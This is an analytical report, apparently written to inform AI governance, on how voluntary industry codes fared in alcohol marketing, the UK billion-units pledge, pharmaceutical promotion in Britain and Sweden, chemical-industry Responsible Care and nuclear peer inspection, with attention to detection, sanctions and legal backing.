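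Academic researchers have reported far more breaches online. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing* cites a small study in which 82% of alcohol brands' Facebook advertisements broke at least one guideline. The British sample covered only paid advertisements, for venues and events as well as drinks, so it left out what brands post on their own pages. The authority's staff also applied their organisation's past rulings, whereas the academic researchers made their own judgements. These differences could explain much of the gap, so neither percentage is a general breach rate for online alcohol marketing.

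Only about 40% of the advertisements the model flagged had possible breaches, and it caught about 65% of all the advertisements with problems. It did better on clear-cut rules than on those that require subjective judgement. It assessed only text and images, so the trial did not measure how many children saw the advertisements. But the model found possible breaches that nobody had complained about, and it could assess thousands of advertisements in minutes. Such screening could make detection much more likely, at least for clear-cut rules.

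### The pledge to remove a billion units

In March 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in England, under which companies and other organisations made voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. The best-known alcohol pledge began in 2012. Thirty-three signatories promised to remove a billion units a year from the market by December 2015, mainly by offering a better choice of weaker drinks. A unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol. Companies released about 52 billion units for sale in Britain in 2011, so the target was a cut of roughly 2%.

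The pledge was also politically useful. The government's 2012 alcohol strategy proposed stronger measures, including a minimum price per unit. Holmes, Angus and Meier (2015), in *UK alcohol industry's 'billion units pledge'*, write that few of these measures had been introduced and that the government increasingly pointed to the pledge instead. In the government news story *New Responsibility Deal alcohol pledges published*, the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, cited the pledge as evidence of "real progress".

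In December 2014 the Department of Health's *Responsibility Deal* (2014) announced that weaker drinks had already removed 1.3 billion units by the end of 2013. To exclude changes in how much people bought, the department held sales volumes at their 2011 level and changed only the average strength of each type of drink:

Units removed = 2011 volume × (2011 strength − 2013 strength)

Beer accounted for 1.2 billion of the units. Its average strength fell from 4.42% to 4.14%. Across the about 4.25 billion litres that companies had released in 2011, that drop of 0.28 percentage points amounts to 11.9 million litres of pure alcohol, or 1.19 billion units.

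The calculation is very sensitive to the starting figure for the strength of beer. In its first report, eight months earlier, the department had put the average strength in 2011 at 4.21%. The tax authority then lowered its figure for the volume of beer released that year but hardly changed the amount of alcohol in it, which raised the average strength to 4.42%. The estimated reduction between 2011 and 2012 rose from 253 million units to 1,111 million, almost entirely because of this revision.

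The department regarded the new data as more accurate. Holmes and colleagues argue that a change in how the tax authority recorded beer accounts for 870 million of the 1.3 billion units. If they are right, the remaining reduction was less than half the target.

They also report that the method changed after public health representatives resigned from the group monitoring the pledge. Under the original method, which analysed all drinks together, the first report would have shown 359 million units added to the market. The change made little difference to the second report.

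### What would have happened without the pledge

Even a genuine fall in strength could have had other causes. British beer was already getting weaker before the pledge, from an average of 4.57% in 2000 to 4.48% in 2010. Two more years at that rate would have removed about 77 million units. A rough calculation shows how much these adjustments matter:

| | Million units |
|---|---|
| The department's estimate for 2011 to 2013 | 1,346 |
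| Change in beer records, as estimated by Holmes and colleagues | −870 |
| Earlier trend in beer strength, continued for two years | −77 |
| Remainder | 399 |

The remaining 399 million units cannot all be attributed to the pledge. In 2011 the government raised the tax on strong beer and cut it on weak beer, which gave brewers a reason to sell weaker beer whether or not they had signed the pledge. The department did not separate the effect of the tax changes from that of the pledge.

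Total alcohol sales show no sign of an extra effect either. The number of units sold in Britain fell by 18% between 2004/05 and 2012/13, or about 2.4% a year. Between 2011 and 2013 it fell by 3.7%, or about 1.9% a year. The periods overlap, so the comparison is rough, but sales did not fall faster once the pledge began.

In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues examined 432 actions that signatories had listed in their plans under four alcohol pledges and judged whether each would have happened without the Deal. They concluded that 65% had already happened or were under way, 24% were possibly due to the Deal, and 11% were likely due to it. They took the companies' statements at face value, so these figures probably overstate the Deal's effect.

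The pledge to remove units did better than the other three. The researchers judged that it had likely prompted action by 36% of its signatories and possibly by another 43%. But of the 22 signatories whose plans they analysed, ten reported developing new, weaker drinks and only five reported removing alcohol from existing ones.

A new weaker drink reduces alcohol consumption only if people drink it instead of a stronger one. Suppose a group buys 100 litres of 4.4% beer, which contains 440 units. A brewer then launches a 2.8% beer, and the group drinks ten litres of it on top of their usual amount. They now drink 468 units, but the average strength of their beer has fallen to about 4.25%. The department's formula applies that average to the original 100 litres and produces a reduction of about 15 units, although the group drank 28 more.

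Holmes and colleagues doubted that the available data could isolate the pledge's effect. They recommended replacing the billion-unit target with measurable alternatives, and suggested that evaluators examine which products companies had introduced or weakened, by how much, and how well they sold. Providing such data was voluntary, and many companies made only general claims. The company that sold Bacardi in Britain, for example, reported that it had reduced the strength of "some products". Reporting also became less frequent. Knai and colleagues found that the share of signatories submitting a progress report fell from 92% in 2013 to 75% in 2014, and that about 14% of the 2014 reports were identical to the previous year's.

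## Medicines: a code with a standing tribunal and published rulings

Medicines companies have built the most developed of the four systems. In Britain and Sweden, permanent bodies rule on complaints about drug promotion and publish their decisions, and national regulators leave much of the enforcement to them. Between 2004 and 2012 these bodies found more than one breach a week in each country. In 2023 the British trade association suspended the Danish manufacturer Novo Nordisk for two years over the hidden promotion of a weight-loss drug, though the company could still sell its medicines in Britain.

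### The international code of 1981

After the World Health Assembly adopted the infant formula code in May 1981, drug companies faced pressure for a similar WHO code on medicines. A senior US health official said his government was "irrevocably opposed" to one. In September the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers' Associations (IFPMA) issued a voluntary code, which the campaigner Beardshaw (1982) called "an apparent effort to defuse the issue". Health Action International, a network of campaign groups, told Assembly delegates that the industry's code lacked "elementary monitoring and enforcement provisions". Social Audit's *Relevant extracts from the IFPMA Code* records the federation's position that self-discipline in marketing serves the public best.

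According to *Drug Labeling In Developing Countries*, the federation resolved 926 complaints between 1982 and 1991 and found breaches in about 56% of them, or roughly 52 a year. Sweden's bodies later found about 60 a year in Sweden alone. The periods and rules differ, but the comparison suggests that the international scheme detected only a small part of the misconduct. Health activists and some pharmaceutical associations also complained that the scheme's requirements were too vague.

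WHO eventually prepared ethical criteria for drug promotion after a 1985 conference in Nairobi. Health Action International's *Blurring the Boundaries* cites a study of several countries that found "very little awareness" of the criteria among doctors, pharmacists and sales representatives in 1996. When the IFPMA revised its own code in the 1990s, Health Action International objected again that the code lacked effective enforcement, according to The Pharma Letter's *HAI slams IFPMA pharma marketing code*. Enforcement developed mainly in national associations.

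### How a British complaint proceeds

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) in 1993 to administer its code. PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025* describes the procedure:

1. Anyone can complain, and people from outside the industry pay nothing. A company with a complaint against a rival must first try to settle it with the rival directly.
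2. A case preparation manager decides whether there is enough evidence to proceed.
3. At least two members of a panel, made up mainly of PMCPA staff, decide whether the complainant has proved a breach on the balance of probabilities. The manager who prepared the case takes no part.
4. Either side can appeal to a board with an independent lawyer in the chair. Industry executives sit on it but must be in the minority in every case.
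5. A company in breach signs an undertaking to stop and pays an administrative charge. In 2025 members paid £5,000 for each matter if they accepted the ruling and £13,000 if they appealed and lost.
6. The PMCPA publishes a report of every completed case. It also advertises breaches of Clause 2, which covers conduct that discredits the industry, in the medical, pharmaceutical and nursing press.

The Appeal Board can also order an audit, a corrective statement or a public reprimand. In the worst cases it reports the company to the ABPI's board, which can suspend or expel a member.

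The PMCPA stresses that its charges "are not fines", because they fund the system. In 2025 they brought in £1.64 million, more than half of its income. This gives the PMCPA a financial reason to find breaches, which is unusual for an industry body. There is no sign that this has led it to find more breaches. The share of cases with at least one breach fell from 74% for complaints received in 2022 to 58% for those received in 2024.

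A company that leaves the British scheme remains subject to the law, whereas Lorillard could escape the 1964 cigarette code by resigning. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces Britain's legal restrictions on drug advertising. If a company rejects the jurisdiction of the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), the PMCPA sends the complaint to the MHRA. The MHRA usually does not investigate a matter that the PMCPA is already examining.

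Sweden's regulator is also legally responsible for policing drug promotion but, according to *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden*, has in effect delegated the task to the trade association. The regulator files complaints with the industry's committee and usually accepts the outcome even when it disagrees. Swedish charges are closer to fines than British ones because they rise with the seriousness of the offence. Zetterqvist and colleagues put them at about €4,500, €10,200 and €15,800 for simple, common and serious offences, with a maximum of about €52,500 for breaking an earlier undertaking. Swedish companies must also send the industry's examiner copies of their printed material, mailings, internet advertisements and films, whereas British companies submit material only on request.

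### Novo Nordisk's weight-loss courses

The case that led to Novo Nordisk's suspension (PMCPA, *Case AUTH/3525/6/21*) began in June 2021, when a complainant who claimed to be a health professional sent the PMCPA a screenshot of a LinkedIn post offering free training in weight management. The linked page said that Novo Nordisk had sponsored the course but had no influence over its content.

Novo Nordisk had agreed to pay for up to 13,000 health professionals to take the course. It also offered each of them a patient group direction, a document that lets pharmacists and nurses supply a medicine without an individual prescription. The direction covered Saxenda, the company's own weight-loss injection, and normally cost £79. By July 2021, 4,399 people had completed the course and 599 had activated the direction.

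The company denied every allegation. It said it had sponsored an independent course at arm's length to encourage safe use of the drug, and its lawyers had approved the arrangement. It also called the complaint malicious and suspected that a complainant was working with a rival company.

The complainant had seen neither the sponsorship contract nor the slides, but Novo Nordisk supplied both in its response. Under the contract, its staff would attend the training and receive participants' names for follow-up. The slides covered Saxenda in detail and other drugs only briefly, and one was titled "Pricing and Potential Profit". Speaker notes comparing three drugs mentioned side effects for the two competing products but none for Saxenda. The ruling rested on the company's own documents, and a complaints body for AI companies would need similar access to internal documents.

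The panel found that Novo Nordisk had disguised promotion as training and had given health professionals an inducement to prescribe. In September 2022 the Appeal Board rejected the company's appeal on every point. At the hearing, Novo Nordisk accepted that it could not have approved the webinar under the code if it had created the material itself. The Appeal Board publicly reprimanded the company and reported it to the ABPI.

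In October a majority of the ABPI's board wanted to suspend Novo Nordisk, but the association's rules require 75%. The board instead ordered an audit to find out whether the case was an isolated lapse. The auditors visited in December, and their report did not reassure the board, which thought the company was only then beginning to put proper controls in place. In March 2023 those voting unanimously suspended the company for two years. They also required two further audits, regular progress reports and advance checks of its materials.

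The suspension took effect almost 21 months after the complaint. Novo Nordisk was "disappointed" but accepted the decision, according to Medical Dialogues' *British pharma trade body suspends Novo Nordisk for 2 years* (2023). Pharmafile's *The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry suspends Novo Nordisk* reports that the company lost membership benefits such as the association's information and briefings. It could still sell and promote medicines. The publicity probably hurt more, since the ABPI had suspended only seven other companies in 40 years, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk returns to ABPI fold after two-year suspension*. Novo Nordisk also paused some of its own activities, including British sponsorships from October 2022 and, later, many dealings between its foreign offices and British health professionals.

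The audits appear to have changed the company more than the loss of benefits did. In April 2024 the ABPI's board acknowledged progress but questioned whether Novo Nordisk's global management was taking the case seriously enough. After another audit, the board voted unanimously in March 2025 to restore full membership without conditions. By then auditors had examined the company three times in under two years. No formula or cigarette company faced that much scrutiny under the codes described above.

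Earlier publicity had not deterred Novo Nordisk. In 2009 the PMCPA issued four Clause 2 rulings against the company for promoting Victoza, a diabetes drug, before it had a licence, some of it at sponsored meetings disguised as scientific ones. Victoza and Saxenda contain the same active ingredient, liraglutide.

### Do many breaches mean bad conduct or good detection?

Zetterqvist and colleagues counted 933 complaints in Britain and 916 in Sweden between 2004 and 2012. The number of cases in breach was equal to 64% of complaints in Britain and 59% in Sweden. Misleading claims were the most common offence in both countries. The two systems received similar numbers of complaints from very different sources:

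| Source of complaint | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies | 26% | 28% |
| Industry bodies' own monitoring | 0.2% | 47% |
| Health professionals | 40% | 7.4% |
| Other individuals, including company staff | 21% | 3.7% |
| Medicines regulator | 0.8% | 11% |

The way cases originate affects which breaches come to light. Monitoring of advertisements produced 44 of Sweden's 101 serious cases, and a system that waited for complaints might have missed many of them. But none of Sweden's serious cases concerned gifts, hospitality or similar benefits for health professionals, whereas Britain had a number of such cases. Monitoring advertisements does not reveal what sales representatives promise doctors in person, but doctors and company staff can report it. Current or former industry employees made 45 of the British complaints and none of the Swedish ones. The British authority keeps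 complainants' names confidential, while Sweden generally does not, which may explain part of the difference.

Falling totals are just as hard to interpret, because they may reflect fewer submissions rather than better behaviour. Breach rulings in Sweden fell by 23% between 2004 and 2012, but the number of promotional items that companies submitted fell by 41%, so rulings per submitted item rose by about 30%. That ratio is only a rough guide, because some rulings concerned material that companies did not have to submit.

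Repeat offences give firmer evidence about conduct because the companies already knew they had broken the rules. Forty-six companies committed at least one serious breach during the study, and seven committed more than ten: Pfizer (19), Bayer (16), GlaxoSmithKline (13), Novo Nordisk and Novartis (12 each), and AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly (11 each). In Sweden, Bayer lost three successive rulings over its claim that its impotence drug Levitra worked rapidly, and continued to make the claim. In 33 British cases, a company had broken an undertaking it gave in an earlier case.

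The pattern has persisted. Five of those seven companies were among the 12 that breached Clause 2 in cases arising from complaints received in 2024, according to the PMCPA. Years of published rulings had not kept them within the code. This is not evidence that large companies behave worse than small ones, because large companies run more campaigns and attract more attention.

On the deterrence condition, the British and Swedish systems have a fairly good chance of detecting violations, at least in printed claims, but their penalties are very small. US companies face much larger penalties. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* (Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari, 2016) compares British rulings on promotion for unapproved uses with US cases started by whistleblowers, who can receive part of the money the government recovers. Between January 2009 and September 2012,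 US authorities recovered almost $10.5 billion from drug companies in whistleblower suits. This was about 0.8% of prescription drug sales, roughly 160 times the share of sales that British companies paid in charges. Some critics consider even the American sums too low, because illegal promotion remained profitable and share prices showed no lasting effect.

### Rival companies as complainants

Competitors are well placed to detect misleading claims. They employ people who know the clinical evidence, they watch each other's advertising, and they lose sales when a rival's false claim succeeds. The American brewers' complaint board gave up this source of information by excluding competitors.

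British rivals also have a reason not to complain. A company whose complaint fails pays the same £5,000 charge per matter as a company that accepts a breach ruling, according to PMCPA's *Administrative charges*. The charge discourages speculative complaints, but it may also discourage sound ones that are hard to prove.

The duty to negotiate first has a similar mixed effect. A quick agreement can stop a misleading advertisement months before a panel would rule on it, but there is no public record and the company pays no charge. The agreement may also not last. In a complaint reported by the PMCPA (2025), Britannia accused EVER Pharma of breaking a commitment from private talks in October 2021. Britannia went to the authority only after new talks failed.

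Rival companies now bring few British cases. They made 26% of complaints between 2004 and 2012, but accounted for only two of the 130 cases that proceeded from complaints received in 2023, five of 119 in 2024 and nine of 100 in 2025. Companies may be settling more disputes privately, or they may have less to complain about. Health professionals are still the largest group of complainants, with 61 cases in 2025, although the authority could verify the complainant's profession in only 15.

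Rivals are also unlikely to report a practice that they all find profitable. A false claim that one drug is safer than another clearly harms the other drug's maker, but generous payments to doctors may not clearly harm any company. A system that relied on competitors to report those payments would probably miss many of them.

### Payments to doctors and health organisations

The ABPI's code requires companies to publish the payments they make to health professionals and health organisations. Most appear in Disclosure UK, a public database covering payments since 2015. Many companies ask doctors for consent before naming them. If a doctor refuses, the company includes the payment only in an anonymous total.

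In the United States, a 2010 law requires manufacturers to tell a federal agency what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals. The agency publishes the payments in a database called Open Payments. Doctors can dispute an entry but cannot keep their names out by refusing consent. As enacted, the law set a penalty of $1,000 to $10,000 for each missing payment, up to $150,000 a year. The annual limit rose to $1 million if the company knew of the omission.

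Novo Nordisk's record shows how incomplete voluntary disclosure can be. In November 2023 the company admitted that it had failed to disclose some payments from 2020 to 2022. According to PMCPA's *Case AUTH/3847/11/23*, the company first put the total at £6.4 million, but its own spreadsheet added up to more than £7.8 million. The missing payments made up between 10% and 14% of what it should have disclosed each year. Staff had not marked some recipients correctly in the finance system, and three unmarked organisations accounted for more than £3 million.

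The admission was only partly voluntary. Novo Nordisk found the discrepancies while gathering documents to answer another complaint, and the audit after the Saxenda case had already identified weaknesses in its disclosure process. The Appeal Board saw "fundamental governance failures", according to the PMCPA's reprimand. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk reprimanded for failing to disclose payments of almost £8m* reports that the public reprimand of July 2024 concerned about 500 payments to more than 150 recipients.

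Three researchers at two universities, who had already found that Novo Nordisk had not disclosed payments to two organisations, then examined a longer period. They compared its disclosures for 2015 to 2022 with the annual accounts and websites of medical associations and patient groups, and alleged that it had left out 30 organisations entirely. In PMCPA's *Case AUTH/3876/2/24*, the panel upheld 48 alleged breaches, including one of Clause 2, and rejected 51. The payments dated from before the company's suspension, but the PMCPA (2025) advertised the Clause 2 breach in February, a month before the ABPI restored its membership.

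Their method worked because British charities have to file public accounts. The researchers could check voluntary disclosures against these legally required records, as King and Lenox had done with chemical emissions. Individual doctors file no such accounts, so outsiders cannot check payments to them this way.

A legal duty would not have prevented the mistakes in Novo Nordisk's finance system, and its penalty might have been modest too. Under the American limits as enacted, three years of unintentional omissions would have cost at most $450,000. The British charges were probably smaller. The panel made 18 breach rulings over the undisclosed £7.8 million, and even if each had carried a separate charge at the 2025 rate for members, the total would have been £90,000, or about 1% of that sum. The American law's clearer advantages are that it names doctors who would rather stay anonymous and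 covers companies that would never have signed a code.

Publicity and audits may also become less effective as offences accumulate. In one later disclosure case, the panel decided not to refer Novo Nordisk for further sanctions, partly because the company was already undergoing audits, according to LBC's *Novo Nordisk reprimanded for allegedly failing to disclose payments*. This avoided punishing the company twice for similar failures, but it also meant that another breach added little to its punishment.

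### The industry's defence and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

The industry argues that its code demands more than the law, that the rules can be updated quickly, and that companies bear the cost. It also sees self-regulation as a way to correct a company's conduct. When the ABPI's board suspended Novo Nordisk, it said the system should be able to bring companies back to the required standard. Novo Nordisk's return after two years of audits supports that argument, although only its future conduct can show whether the change lasts.

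The PMCPA also reports that companies and complainants accepted, or the Appeal Board upheld, 98% of the panel's rulings on complaints received in 2024. The figure is high mainly because the parties appealed only 40 of 1,000 rulings, and 19 of those 40 appeals succeeded. Companies may accept a doubtful ruling because losing an appeal raises the charge from £5,000 to £13,000.

Delay has been a more obvious weakness. Complaints received in 2023 took an average of 60 weeks to complete, long enough for many campaigns to end. The authority hired more staff and issued 161 rulings in 2025, up from 104 the year before. *2025 Annual Report* (Fell, 2026) gives an average of 34 weeks for complaints received in 2025, but that covers only the 77 of 100 cases completed by the end of June 2026, and the remaining cases will raise the average.

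Companies still report some of their own breaches. Pfizer admitted providing business-class flights to British health professionals, and the authority ruled that the company had failed to ensure appropriate hospitality, according to GRIP's *Pfizer receives PMCPA censure for providing business-class flights to UK HCPs*.

A company can currently leave the scheme while a complaint against it is pending. The MHRA can then take up the matter, but this may delay action, and the PMCPA has sometimes been unable to recover its costs. In August 2026 the PMCPA (2026) proposed that a company remain liable for every complaint received before it gave notice of leaving. The PMCPA also wants to examine a wider range of promotional material and activities without waiting for complaints, which could address the weakness in monitoring that Zetterqvist and colleagues identified.

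Another proposal could make breaches harder to detect. The authority would normally reject complaints about conduct more than two years old, or more than six months old for employees' personal social media posts. It argues that old cases take staff away from current risks to patients. It had rejected only three complaints under a trial of the rule that began in June 2025. But undisclosed payments can take years to uncover, and the limit could have excluded much of the university researchers' complaint, which went back to 2015. The authority could still make exceptions, for example where patients' safety is at stake.

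The authority decided against a more lenient rule for social media that would have let a company avoid a case by removing a post within 48 hours. Most of a post's effect comes in those 48 hours, and the authority feared that companies would take more risks without the threat of a published case. The consultation closed on 21 September 2026, and the authority plans to introduce new rules in early 2027 if the ABPI's members approve them.

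## Which features went with compliance

Companies kept voluntary promises best when outsiders could check compliance and a regulator still had power over any company that left the scheme. This pattern is based on a handful of codes that differ in many ways, but three other industries help to test it. American nuclear operators inspect each other's plants, apparently with good results, and a strong regulator oversees them. In aviation, people report their own mistakes so that others can learn from them. Chemical companies added outside certification to their code in 2005, but studies have found no clear improvement from it.

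### The health codes compared

| | Infant formula (1981) | US cigarettes (1964) | US alcohol | British alcohol pledge (2012) | British medicines | Swedish medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | World Health Assembly | Nine manufacturers | Three trade associations | Companies, under a government scheme | Trade association | Trade association |
| Coverage | All makers in principle, but only 8 of 18 large ones have a policy | Members' advertising; two companies left | Mainly members' advertising | 33 signatories | Promotion of prescription drugs | Drug promotion |
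| Monitor | Campaigners, researchers, some governments | Administrator, before publication | Companies' own audits, occasional federal reviews | Health department, using tax data | Mostly complainants | Appointed physician and complainants |
| Judge | None internationally | Administrator from outside the industry | Executives, association officers or outsiders, depending on the drink | None | Panel, with an appeal board | Physician or committee |
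| Heaviest sanction used | Consumer boycott | No known fine | Adverse ruling | None | Two-year suspension with repeated audits | Charges, at most about €52,500 |
| Legal backing | Some law in 146 of 194 countries | None for the code itself | None for the audience limit, but a regulator can demand data | None | Regulator enforces advertising law | Regulator leaves most cases to the industry |
| Measured outcome | Best of 18 companies scored 37% | No breach rate; main message of advertisements unchanged | 93% of placements met the audience limit | 1.3 billion units announced, about 0.4 billion after corrections | 597 cases in breach, 2004–2012 | 536 cases in breach, 2004–2012 |

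The outcomes in the last row are too different to rank the codes by. The number of British rulings depends on how many people complain, and a formula company's score depends on which milks the assessor includes. Comparing rules or years within one industry is safer.

Companies kept easily checked rules better than vague ones. American alcohol advertisements mostly met the numerical audience limit, but studies often found breaches of content rules. Cigarette makers likewise printed official tar ratings for years while violating their own code's content rules.

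The rules that were easy to check may also have been easy to comply with. An audience limit of 28.4% left most programmes open to beer commercials, and printing a tar rating did a cigarette company little harm once its rivals did the same. In the deterrence condition, a small gain from cheating (G) can produce the same good compliance record as a high chance of detection (p).

Companies also behaved better under outside scrutiny, such as federal reviews of alcohol advertising, the Nestlé boycott and the audits of Novo Nordisk. Legal backing matters most when a company wants to leave a voluntary code, as the contrast between Lorillard and British drug companies shows. But a law is not enough if it isn't enforced, as with Cambodia's rules on formula.

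Independent authorship did not go with better compliance. The infant formula code is the only one in the table that an outside body wrote, and companies score badly against it. This is partly because the World Health Assembly wrote stricter rules than the companies would have chosen, so a company that scores low against a strict code may behave better than one that scores high against a lax code.

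### How little six codes can prove

The useful features tend to occur together. Both medicines codes have a permanent judge, published rulings, financial charges and a state regulator, so the table cannot show which of these matters most. Even if each of the table's first six features were rated only as strong or weak, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table contains only six codes.

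Nobody assigned these codes at random, either. Nash observed that trade associations tend to adopt them in industries the public already distrusts. An industry with a code may therefore behave worse than one without, even if the code helps. Strong monitoring, as in Sweden, also makes a code look worse because it detects more violations.

Another problem is the lack of a comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that in industries with few companies, almost all of them usually adopt a programme at the same time. Researchers then have no non-members to compare them with. The chemical industry is an exception, because most American chemical firms never joined Responsible Care.

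### Responsible Care before and after certification

King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care cut their toxic emissions no faster than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought the evidence was inconclusive, because the model that controlled for fixed differences between firms relied on the few firms that joined or left the program during the study. King and Lenox also estimated plant size partly from production ratios that plants reported to the government, and these ratios were unreliable. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% should have reported a ratio of 0.8, but might have reported 8 or 80.

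Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to isolate the effect of membership by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local rules force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs the company less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. Their final estimate was that members' plants emitted 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants of non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year at the time.

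The same two researchers found a much more favourable result on accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated that it prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be a reduction of about 15% from the same starting rate.

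A plausible reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that companies have their own motives for preventing explosions. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and gets into the newspapers, while routine emissions may cost the company very little.

Outsiders had trouble checking members in the programme's early years. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, phoned 192 member plants with nine questions about their policies, which the code required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). The association introduced peer reviews in 1996, but these were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

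From 2005 the association required members to be certified by an independent auditor every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

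These results count against the idea that an outside auditor is enough to make a code work, but they do not show that audits are useless. The auditors certified management practices, so a plant with good procedures could pass without cutting its emissions. Certification may also have come too late to add much. Li and colleagues write that by 2002 the association recognised that American regulation had caught up with the code's requirements. They also cite studies in which plants certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved their environmental performance.

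The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still requires outside audits, and nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo them. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, there is no way to tell whether the programme contributed to the reduction.

### Why companies police each other

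When one company's accident damages the whole industry, its competitors have a reason to care about its safety. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured this effect in the chemical industry by tracking the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents. They included accidents between 1980 and 2000 in which someone was hurt or killed, but left out the 1984 Bhopal disaster because it was so extreme.

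Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%. Over the whole period, an average accident cost the company responsible about 1.4%, so after Bhopal a competitor's accident could hurt a company almost as much as one of its own.

Losses of this size can justify spending money on a competitor's safety. Suppose an industry has 20 careful companies, each worth €10 billion, and one careless company. Suppose also that an accident at the careless company would cost each of the others 1.1% of its value, or €110 million. An inspection scheme that lowers the chance of the accident by five percentage points is then worth €5.5 million to each careful company and €110 million to all 20 together. If the scheme costs €50 million, no company would pay for it alone,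 but all 20 would gain by splitting the bill.

Each company would still prefer the others to pay. A firm outside the trade association also benefits from a safer industry and, as Nash notes, can get many of the association's other benefits, such as lobbying, without joining. A shared fate therefore gives companies a reason to set up a joint scheme, but they still need a way to make everyone take part.

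Companies can also protect a shared reputation without becoming safer. After Responsible Care began, the average accident's cost to other companies fell to almost nothing, although members were not cutting pollution faster than non-members. Barnett and King found that this drop came from accidents at member companies. They suggest openness was the reason. Members held thousands of plant tours for neighbours and coordinated their response when something went wrong.

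Fading memories of Bhopal might also explain the fall. Barnett and King found no significant effect of the time since the disaster, but their models explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in share prices. Their results are stronger evidence that companies shared a risk than that the risk led them to create the programme. Barnett and King take no position on why companies created it.

King and Lenox argue that overfishing hurts the people who fish, whereas pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through its reputation, which a trade association can defend by influencing public opinion. This difference may be one reason Sharma and co-authors judged self-regulation an "abject failure" in tobacco but more successful in forestry and marine fisheries.

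The makers of formula, cigarettes, alcohol and medicines also share a reputation, but they rarely face a single event like Bhopal. A smoker's cancer develops over decades and is hard to trace to one company's breach of an advertising code. A breach may also win customers from competitors, which gives those competitors a reason to report it, as drug companies sometimes do, or to copy it, as cigarette makers did with Lorillard's tar claims.

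### Nuclear power: peer inspection with a regulator behind it

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to strict government rules. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman said the operators shared a fate: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

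The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and the system worked as follows:

1. A team of about 20 people inspected every site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The work took five to six weeks, including two on site.
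2. INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president revealed all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A grade of 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.
3. The industry's mutual insurer saw the ratings and charged the best sites lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover. None had left.
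4. INPO reported serious problems at particular plants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.

INPO showed its power at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems starting in 1984, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response and scheduled more inspections. Its concerns prompted the regulator to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel convened by INPO called it seriously flawed. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

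Both parts of the deterrence condition, the chance of detection and the severity of the penalty, were stronger here than in the health codes. Inspectors visited every plant whether or not anyone complained, so they were likely to find serious problems. A poor grade could lead to embarrassment in front of other chief executives, higher premiums and, in the worst case, the loss of all the plant's earnings.

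American reactors have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns since INPO began its work. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) includes INPO's own account, which reports record levels of performance at the end of 2024. The account also reports that emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, and that the industry was struggling to meet its goal of halving the number of serious events.

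It is uncertain how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every company licensed to operate a commercial nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there is no comparison group. The regulator was also inspecting the same plants. In 1991 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no evidence that the regulator was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

Other industries may find the model hard to copy. King and Lenox note that the nuclear industry had few companies, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the regulator could punish those that did not cooperate. Another limitation is that INPO keeps its reports secret from the public, which has to rely on the regulator and the insurer to act on them. INPO argues that utility staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could read the reports.

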